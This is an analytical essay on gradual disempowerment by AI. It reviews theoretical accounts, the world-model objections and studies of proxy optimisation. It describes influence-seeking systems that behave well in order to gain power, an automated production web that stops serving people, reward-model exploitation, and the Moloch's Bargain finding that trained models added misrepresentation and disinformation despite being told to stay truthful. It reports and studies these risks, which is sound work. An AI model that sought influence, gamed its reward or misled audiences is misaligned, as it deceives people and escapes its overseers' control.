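# Gradual disempowerment by AI systems without physical competence

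## The gradual accounts and the question they raise

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of people's ability to steer the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them there, without a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the idea under this name, though parts of it are older. It belongs to a wider debate about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. The best-known scenarios in that debate are abrupt. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources, including human bodies, to make more paperclips. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls such scenarios decisive. The gradual accounts start from ordinary delegation, in which people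 let an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before. For example, a firm lets software choose its suppliers or a ministry lets software draft its rules, and each handover makes sense to the people who agree to it.

Sceptics often answer arguments about AI risk by saying that AI systems, especially language models (programs trained to predict text), lack a good enough world model to be dangerous. A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of an action. This world-model objection plainly matters for a machine that has to build its own factories or weapons. Machines that are slowly given more decisions to make may need much less understanding, and the gradual accounts raise the question of how much less.

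### Four accounts

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the oldest of the four accounts. It describes two failures that make each other worse. The first arises because some goals are hard to measure. Software can learn by trial and error to win Bob's vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but it cannot learn this way to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. Institutions therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as reported crime in place of actual crime. Machine learning is used to optimise the proxies more and more strongly, until a police force with excellent figures is hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People correct the proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to fix. The second failure is influence-seeking, behaviour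 that keeps or expands a system's own power, whatever its task. Training selects for good performance, and an influence-seeking system would perform well in order to gain influence. Such systems might stay useful until a war or a cyberattack set off failures in many automated institutions at once. Christiano thinks it very plausible that training would produce them by default, but he does not know how often.

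In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story about a "production web" that begins with software for advising managers. The software turns out to be able to direct staff without the managers, and versions of it spread through nearly every industry. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people, and life improves in almost every country. Firms that insist on human workers lose to automated ones. Automated firms prefer to trade with one another because the deals close faster, and eventually companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply each other in a closed loop. The loop no longer depends on people for production or consumption, so the companies have no commercial reason to protect people, and they deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Critch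 and Russell attribute the outcome to competition and to people's failure to agree on when to slow down, rather than to any single developer.

Kasirzadeh contrasts an accumulative hypothesis with the decisive one. Smaller AI-related harms, each survivable alone, build up and interact, wearing down society's capacity to recover until some trigger brings an irreversible collapse. A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates this. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure, states watch their citizens closely, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 (an illustrative figure, not a forecast). Then a cyberattack blacks out three continents, markets crash, and distrustful populations cannot organise a response. Lost influence is one of several weaknesses that make the collapse possible here, whereas for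 Kulveit and colleagues it is the catastrophe itself. To the objection that earlier civilisations fell without dooming humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains why a collapse might reach everywhere better than it explains why nobody could ever rebuild.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on all three. Their January 2025 paper argues that in the economy, culture and the state, AI will offer a more competitive substitute for people, so anyone who resists the substitution eventually loses ground to someone who does not. The argument does not require misalignment in the usual sense, where an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The drift would occur even if every system followed its instructions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented the case as a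 position paper that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

None of the four accounts includes an experiment. Critch and Russell label their story fictional, and Christiano grants that any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be improbable. The accounts propose mechanisms, and a reader can accept some of the links in them and reject others.

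### The six claims

The 2025 paper lays out its argument as six claims, which makes it the easiest of the four to take apart.

1. People live with large societal systems, such as governments and economies, that broadly deliver what people want. Nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees it.
2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate human acts such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and cognition.
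3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and cognition, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the next. Economic power can shape regulation, for instance, and favourable regulation brings more economic power.
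6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for the fit between a whole society's systems and what people want, while most writers on AI apply it to a single machine. Their second claim is that this fit has an explicit and an implicit part. People exert explicit control when they deliberately vote, boycott, donate, regulate, or pay more for products that match their values. The implicit part is leverage, the influence people have over an institution because it needs their work, money or consent. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because someone needs their work. A government that mistreats too many families has to worry about the soldiers and police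 officers who come from them. Until now, even a belief that harmed its followers could last only if enough of them stayed alive and functioning to pass it on.

The two parts are less separate than the terms suggest. The paper lists strikes as deliberate acts, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers' spending matters. If a country kept its elections, its shops and its right to strike while software took over most paid work, every explicit channel would still formally exist, but several would have lost what made them effective. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third claim.

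The claim that people have implicit influence over institutions because institutions need them is also the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues concede that people overlook this influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The closest example they offer is a state that lives on oil revenue and needs little from its taxpayers. Nobody has seen voters try to govern institutions that don't need people either, so a sceptic may suppose that ballots and courts alone would work better than the paper allows.

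### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The end state may be relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, or the more severe absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs.

A made-up example illustrates how relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people command 80 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and people command 120, while AI systems direct the rest towards data centres and other AI systems. People are 50% richer, but their share has dropped from 80% to 12%. This is relative disempowerment, though it may look like a boom to the people living through it. If automated firms then bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until necessities cost four times as much, the 120 units buy only what 30 used to buy. If a decent minimum of food, housing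 and heat took 40 units at the old prices, people have fallen into absolute disempowerment, even though the economy is ten times its former size.

In the paper's economic version, the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, tends towards zero, and people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income. For culture, the paper offers a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. A relatively disempowered citizen might enjoy low crime and efficient public services but have no practical way to change a policy. For culture and the state, the absolute version stretches the term beyond basic needs to cover a culture that people can no longer understand or benefit from, and a state that treats human input as an error or a threat.

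Either degree would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but neither is permanent by definition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a framework for analysing such pathways. People often delegate decisions and later take them back. On their criteria, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so evidence of growing dependence supports only the first condition. Extinction is a further claim, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly follow.

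### Knowing about matter and acting on it

Physical competence means both knowing how physical things behave and being able to act on them. The world-model objection often conflates these two abilities, but a system can have a lot of one and none of the other.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has been trying this in public. It put an AI agent named Luna in charge of a shop in the city, with a corporate credit card, a phone number, internet access and a view through the security cameras. The company told the trade news site blooloop that Luna had to hire people because it has no body and general-purpose robots are not yet good enough. Luna found painters online and briefed them by phone, used gig workers to build the shop, and interviewed and chose staff to run it. Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time staff and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office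 launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). At a café the company opened in Stockholm, another agent, Mona, handles hiring and stock while human baristas make and serve the coffee, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported.

So people can do the physical work, and here they also supplied some of the knowledge. According to the company's account, relayed by Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona's gap in physical knowledge cost only the price of some eggs because the staff knew better.

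The experiments are small, and much of the evidence comes from the company that runs them. They show that an AI system can get physical work done by paying for it, but they are much weaker evidence that it can run a business well. When Daily Sabah reported on the café, it had taken in a little over $5,700 since mid-April, and less than $5,000 of its starting budget remained. The legal employer is still a human company, which could end the arrangement at any time. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similarly limited conclusion from research on language models that use software tools. These models can have effects through software, organisations and human operators without a robotic body, but tests of tool use do not establish that they could reliably run systems such as critical infrastructure.

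### Three questions for each link

Each step in a gradual account raises three questions about the AI: whether it must understand physical causes, whether it must act physically or can have people do that for it, and whether it must predict how people, organisations or software will respond.

The answers can change within a single story. At the start of the production web, software reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends decisions to managers, which requires no robots and little knowledge of physics. By the end, the loop relies on automated factories, construction firms and freight, and Critch and Russell include robotic workers in it. If the companies hired people to do that work instead, the loop would not be closed, because the companies would still need them. Kasirzadeh's blackout is an intermediate case, since attackers have to know how a power grid fails but can bring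 it down without touching it.

The difficulty for Kulveit and colleagues is in their third claim, which covers both human labour and human cognition. An AI that could replace only cognitive work, which is done with information alone, would remove part of people's leverage. People who drive, build, nurse and repair would keep the rest, because physical work needs hands or a body on site.

Once an AI can hire people to do physical work, the world-model objection is strongest on the question of prediction. A world model covers what follows from an action, and the action may be a price cut, a job offer or a letter to a regulator. Luna's phone calls to painters were useful only if the painters answered, agreed and turned up. But an AI may need less foresight than the objection assumes. In Christiano's example of influencing Bob's vote, an AI could either build a model that predicts what will persuade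 him or try many messages and keep whatever works. The second method requires many attempts and a quick, reliable measure of success, but very little understanding of Bob.

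## The world-model objection in three forms

A system can use trial and error to persuade someone because a failed message does little harm. When a failed attempt would mean losing a factory or a court case, the system does better to predict the result first, and for that it needs a world model. Sceptics who deny that language models have world models can mean three different things. The physical objection is that the models do not understand physical objects. The coherence objection is that they have no coherent picture of anything, physical or otherwise. The novelty objection is that they cannot learn or plan in situations unlike those in their training. Evidence against one of these objections often does not refute the others.

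### How a system plans with a world model

In its simplest form, a world model is a function that takes the present state, s, and a possible action, a, and returns the next state: s′ = f(s, a). When the outcome is uncertain, it returns a probability for each possible next state, P(s′ | s, a). To plan, a system runs the function for every available action, feeds each predicted state back in to look further ahead, scores the end states against its goal, and takes the first step of the best sequence. Yann LeCun, whose neural networks underlie much of modern computer vision, gave essentially this definition in an April 2026 lecture, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

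Suppose a program orders bread for a café. The café has 10 loaves left, the program can order 0, 20 or 40 more at $2 each, a loaf sells for $5, and unsold loaves are thrown away. If the program's model predicts demand for 25 loaves, the predicted earnings are $50 from ordering none, $85 from ordering 20 and $45 from ordering 40, so it orders 20. A program with the fixed rule "order 20 every Thursday" would do equally well without a model. Then the office block next door closes and demand falls to 5 loaves. A model that ties demand to the office predicts that ordering nothing will earn $25 and ordering 20 will lose $15, so the program with the model stops ordering, while the one with the fixed rule still orders 20.

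Researchers disagree about how much a world model must contain. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal record of some set of entities, without mentioning actions. A ledger would meet his definition but not LeCun's, which requires a world model to make predictions.

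*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, sufficiently general agents must encode a model of their environment. In this setting, the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random, and the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action. The theorem covers any agent that stays within a set margin of the best possible performance across a sufficiently varied collection of goals, including goals with several steps. Such an agent's choices contain enough information for an outsider to reconstruct how the environment works. Roughly, if an agent reliably picks the better of two bets about where a door leads, its picks reveal what it expects behind the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of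 their environment and make some of their choices at random, and shows that less general agents also encode a model.

Given the theorem, a sceptic cannot consistently hold that a system achieves many kinds of multi-step goals but has no world model. The sceptic can still hold that today's systems are not that general. The theorem also does not show that a narrow agent has a world model. The fixed bread rule, for example, does well on one task as long as nothing changes.

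### The physical objection

LeCun begins his case by arguing that machines still lack basic physical skills. He told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that there are no domestic robots and no Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere without human help, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He also said that no machine can do what a ten-year-old, or even a house cat, can do.

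Part of LeCun's explanation is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone as all the text on the internet contains. That text comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, which a person would need about 400,000 years to read. (If the child is awake twelve hours a day, the visual intake is about 1.6 megabytes a second.) The other part is that video is harder to predict than text. A language model can score every word in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list the possible next frames of a video that way, and a system that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurred average. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the scene and discards unpredictable details, such as the path of each droplet when a bottle smashes.

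The byte count is weaker evidence than it seems. Video is highly repetitive, as LeCun grants, so equal numbers of bytes need not hold equal amounts of information. His better point is that a child's sensory data and books may teach different things, but the byte count doesn't measure that. The absence of household robots is stronger evidence, but such a robot needs both knowledge of how plates behave and a hand that can hold one, and we can't tell from its absence which is lacking. LeCun does make a claim about knowledge alone. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as industrial sensor data. He has a commercial interest in this claim, since his start-up AMI Labs raised over $1 billion to build the alternative and counts factories among its intended customers.

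LeCun concedes that language models handle sequences of symbols well: they pass the bar exam, write code and summarise text. This matters as much for the gradual accounts as his objection does, because a good deal of the work that people would hand over first, as in the early chapters of Critch and Russell's production web, is of this kind. He also complains that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. That complaint is not limited to physical tasks, and is a warning about using such agents at all.

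### The coherence objection

Marcus makes the broader claim that language models make many kinds of errors because they don't keep explicit, updated records of the world. Classical software keeps such records, such as the position of each chess piece, and updates them after every event. Nobody can open a language model and point to where it stores what it has learned about a given person. A chatbot could explain correctly that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then make that move in a game. A newspaper's summer reading feature credited real authors with books that did not exist, and lawyers have filed briefs citing invented cases. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, the model said it would stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days.

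These anecdotes date from 2025 or earlier, and a critic can always pick out a model's worst failures. Researchers have tested the claim more systematically in small worlds where they know the true rules. Marcus names a study of the board game Othello as the only solid result against his view.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language-model-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played in each game, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the network again. The error rate on games with that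 opening rose only to 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network by training a probe, a small separate program, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Finally, they altered the internal activity so that the probe read a white disc as black, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This last step matters most because it shows that the internal board affects the network's predictions, whereas a probe alone might pick up information that the network never uses.

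Two years later, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading such tests can be in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them, wrote each route as a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next turn. Nearly every predicted turn was legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen in training. A probe could read the taxi's current corner from the networks' internal activity in more than 90% of cases.

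Vafa and colleagues added a stricter test. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same turns are open after both, so a network with a map should accept the same continuations. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 on this test, where a true map scores 1. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by another network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. A few mistakes in the directions could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions drawn from the real map, the reconstructed map was far closer to Manhattan.

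The network trained on shortest routes often failed when it was forced to take detours. When the researchers gave each proposed turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. A network trained on random wanderings through the city still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed the stricter test, while one trained on championship games did badly. Expert games and efficient routes rarely show what to do after a mistake, so a network trained only on them has little chance to learn it.

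Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the question to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) above 0.9999. The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, F = G·m₁m₂/r², which generated the orbits. They trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

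This is the bread rule on a larger scale, since the model predicts extremely well within the familiar task but has no usable knowledge of causes outside it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, treats the failure as unexplained and examines inductive biases, the assumptions a learner uses to fill gaps in its data. These assumptions evidently matter, because an earlier team recovered the law of gravity from orbital data by building Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network.

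It is unclear how much of this carries over to full language models, because those networks were small and each learned from one kind of sequence. The 2024 study did include language models, which had to solve seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted different further clues depending on which set it had seen, and it scored 0.21 on the test that the taxi networks had failed. In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the positions of planets in five solar systems with a few of the forces filled in, and most of their guesses at the rest were poor. However, the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, which makes this a severe test of physical understanding. The studies firmly establish that a system can score near 100% on a task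 with an incoherent model of it, but these language models are now at least a generation old, so the results cannot establish that the systems of late 2026 are incoherent.

### The novelty objection

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test of performance in unfamiliar situations, made up of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover what the actions do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. General knowledge is of little use because the games contain no words or cultural symbols, and their designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games.

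The Foundation stated the novelty objection in the same paper. It says today's reasoning models can automate a domain if their training covers it well and answers in it can be checked exactly, as in programming. It argues that human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge of a domain in this way, and that the games measure this gap. The games' scoring also penalizes blind trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level's score is the square of the ratio of human to machine actions, so a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1%.

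When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI model scored 0.37%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra's two figures come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and determines what it sees and can carry forward. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Memory makes a large difference. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% on the Standard harness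 at maximum effort. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

Which figure is relevant to gradual disempowerment depends on the question. Comparing models requires the Standard harness, but a firm that hands over decisions will buy the model together with the developer's software, so the higher figure is closer to what it would be using. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. A test with Duke University supports his objection. An earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and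 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Records of Astra's play also bear on the coherence objection. Astra wrote itself compact notes in an invented shorthand, listing where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote programs that modelled guards and patrols in a maze game and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their whole method on this approach in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games, though ARC Prize has not verified the score, and they reran weak games with a stronger model and kept the better result. A file of rules that a system corrects after each surprise is a persistent,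 stable and updatable record of the kind Marcus asked for. The file sits outside the neural network, but that should matter much less to an employer than it may to a theorist of the mind.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are deterministic and closed-ended, and nothing moves while the player thinks. Opus 5 may also have been familiar with this kind of puzzle, since Anthropic developed it after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less on its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The blanket claim that AI systems cannot learn new rules is no longer tenable, but there is much less evidence that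 they can do so in open-ended settings.

Forecasting tournaments come closer to the setting that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe. Entrants assign probabilities to elections, court rulings or prices, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known, so no entrant can have memorised the answers. A strong record would suggest that a system can anticipate institutions, if it did more than copy existing odds. But it would not show that the system can predict the effects of actions, which LeCun's definition includes. A forecaster may correctly predict that a merger will go through without knowing what would happen if it lowered its own bid.

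### Are institutions made of text?

A defender of the gradual accounts can concede most of the physical objection and still resist its conclusion, because laws, contracts and financial accounts are texts that help create what they describe. Unlike the fragility of a glass, a debt of $500 exists largely because a contract and a ledger record it. A company exists because someone registered it. A system trained on text might therefore model a tax office better than a teapot, since much of what makes up a tax office is text. LeCun's remark about the bar exam also suggests this.

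The reply has a weakness even for tasks that involve no physical objects. The seating puzzles consisted entirely of text, yet GPT-4's picture of them was incoherent, and the invented court cases were errors about documents. The taxi networks showed that training data matters too. Routine invoices and minutes resemble the shortest routes, because they mostly record business that went as planned. Legal text may include more detours, because judgments, audits and accident reports record what went wrong. That is a conjecture that none of these experiments tests.

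The more serious counter-argument is that institutional documents are full of claims about physical facts. Suppose a dairy's accounts list 400 crates of milk, and the refrigeration fails on a Saturday night. On Monday the accounts still list 400 crates, though the milk is now worthless. Whether the dairy has broken its contract to deliver fresh milk depends on the temperature of a warehouse, and whether its insurer must pay may depend on how a compressor failed. A system that reads every document correctly will make the wrong decision until a person or a sensor corrects the record. Mona's order of 120 eggs was a small case of this, because the order was valid on paper but the café had no stove.

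A system can learn rules and obligations from text, but it depends on others for the facts to which they apply. Human managers are often in the same position. A finance director in London who has never seen the warehouse where his company stores milk also relies on someone's stock report, but he has handled milk and would think to ask about refrigeration.

### What each objection would have to establish

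In the gradual accounts, people hand over decisions to AI systems, keep doing so, and lose the ability to take them back. These accounts do not require the systems to understand the world. An objection defeats such an account only if it shows that one of those steps would not happen.

Language models' limited knowledge of objects is not enough to support the physical objection. The objection also requires either that institutions cannot delegate decisions without delegating the physical knowledge behind them, or that their dependence on people gives those people enough leverage to steer them. The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café suggest that the first condition is false, since the staff there supplied the missing knowledge. The second is more promising, but it would block only the closed loop at the end of Critch and Russell's story, not the earlier replacement of managers.

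The coherence objection works only if errors appear early and are easy to notice. A taxi company that tested the shortest-route network on ordinary days would have seen valid directions 99% of the time and might well have adopted it. The faults would have appeared with the first road closures, perhaps after the drivers had stopped learning the streets. Marcus argues that incoherence makes reliance on language models dangerous, but people may rely on them anyway. To rebut an account of gradual disempowerment, a sceptic would also have to argue that employers and officials notice such faults in time and act on them.

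The novelty objection holds only if institutions meet new situations often enough to keep people in charge, and those people stay practised enough to deal with them. After the ARC-AGI-3 results, it can no longer rest on AI systems being unable to work out unfamiliar rules, so it has to rest on the difference between a closed game and an open society. Its best remaining support is the Foundation's condition about exact feedback, because no one can check exactly whether a school has educated its pupils or a police force has made a city safer. But an institution that judges its success by exam results or crime figures supplies exact feedback itself, though only on a proxy for its actual goal.

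## Optimising for what can be measured

When an institution judges itself by crime figures or exam results, software can improve the figures by trial and error without understanding crime or schools. The first half of *What failure looks like* describes how this could lead to people no longer being able to steer the result.

### From a purpose to a number

Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder ones people actually have. For example, reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than how good a life is. A police chief can count reported crimes, but prevented burglaries leave no record.

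Institutions often have to use such stand-ins. Social media platforms want to entertain their users so that they stay and see advertisements. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), that goal is too broad for deciding which post to show a particular user at a particular moment. The roughly 42 million people who use X (formerly Twitter) each day together write about 400 million posts, and each person reads only a few hundred. The platform's software therefore predicts something narrower, such as whether a user will reply to a post, repost it or linger on it.

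A firm that uses a language model may still end up optimising for what it can measure. It can now ask in plain English for satisfied customers rather than sales, but it will still want a number to judge how well the system is doing. If it trains the system on that number, the number may affect the system's behaviour more than the instruction does.

Advertisers and campaign managers tried out messages on voters long before machine learning. Christiano claims that machine learning lets them try vastly more strategies, which strengthens institutions' existing bias towards measurable goals. He expects the results to get worse with time, until companies that pursue profit manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Legislators who optimise laws to look like solutions would damage the public's ability to see the problems. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world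 would have advisers who manipulate them into thinking that they have.

### How more search widens the gap

Trying more strategies makes the figures less trustworthy. Suppose a police force tests different ways of policing and adopts the one with the highest score, measured by the fall in reported crime. Each method's score is the sum of its true value, which is the crime it really prevents, and an error, which might come from victims who stop reporting crimes. Suppose also that the true value and the error are independent, and that each varies between methods according to a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

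If the force tries 10 methods, the winner's expected score is about 2.2. True value and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is true value, and the winner's true value is about 1.1. If the force tries 1,000 methods, the winner's expected score is about 4.6 and its true value is about 2.3. The gap between score and true value roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3. (The best of 10 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. The score's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.)

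The true value has also doubled, which complicates Christiano's argument. A growing gap is not a loss in itself, and the public in this example should prefer the longer search. The harm would have to come from people who take the 4.6 at face value and, for example, close the complaints office because they believe crime is low.

The comforting result also depends on errors rarely being extreme. Suppose one method in 1,000 contains a loophole, such as a reporting line that nobody answers, which adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the score without affecting how much crime the method prevents. A force that tries 10 methods finds a loophole about 1% of the time, so the average true value of its winner is still about 1.1. A force that tries 1,000 methods finds at least one loophole 63% of the time, and the average falls to about 0.8. At 10,000 methods, the winner almost always contains a loophole,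 and its average true value is 0, the same as that of a method picked at random.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about when this happens. Suppose that a strategy's score is its true value V plus an error X, and that someone accepts only strategies that score at least t. The expected true value of the accepted strategies is then E[V | X + V ≥ t]. If the error is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, this expected value falls back to E[V], the average over all strategies, as t rises, because the very high scores come from error. If the chance of an extreme error instead shrinks fast enough, and there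 is no upper limit on V, the expected true value grows without limit.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will rate highly, and developers train the chatbot to score well with it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, that penalty can fail completely. For example, a chatbot could leave 999 of every 1,000 answers unchanged and replace the other with one that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. Its average score would rise by about 10 points, but the penalty would barely increase as long as such answers were not too rare in the original chatbot's output.

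Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They do not think this settles the matter, because their reassuring theorems assume that error and true value are independent, which they expect real errors to violate. In one of their examples, errors affect only strategies of middling true value, so a long enough search always ends with one of those strategies, even though the errors are light-tailed. Crime figures could easily behave like this, since a police force that already prevents a lot of crime has less reason to falsify its figures than a mediocre one.

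Effort is also limited. An officer who spends the afternoon reclassifying burglaries as lost property has less time to look for burglars, so improving the score may directly reduce true value.

### Sales, votes and clicks

The mathematics does not settle whether real systems behave like the benign case or the bad one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) investigated this with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another language model, playing an audience of 20 people with invented biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the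 audience members had thought about each version.

They compared each trained model with its untrained copy on items that it had not seen. The audience chose between the two models' messages, and GPT-4o checked each message for harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
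| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and the encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models, nine of the ten combinations of model and measure got worse, and the exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. The changes could be subtle. An untrained model did not mention the material of a watch case, while the version trained with text feedback called it silicone, which the product description did not support. A post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. The models made these changes even though their instructions told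 them to stay truthful.

The paper's headline percentages make the effects look larger than they are. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain came from Llama trained by the other method. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The set-up may also exaggerate the rewards of lying, because the simulated customers could not look up the watch case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. They checked one result with people, who only had to say which product description would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's description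 over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).
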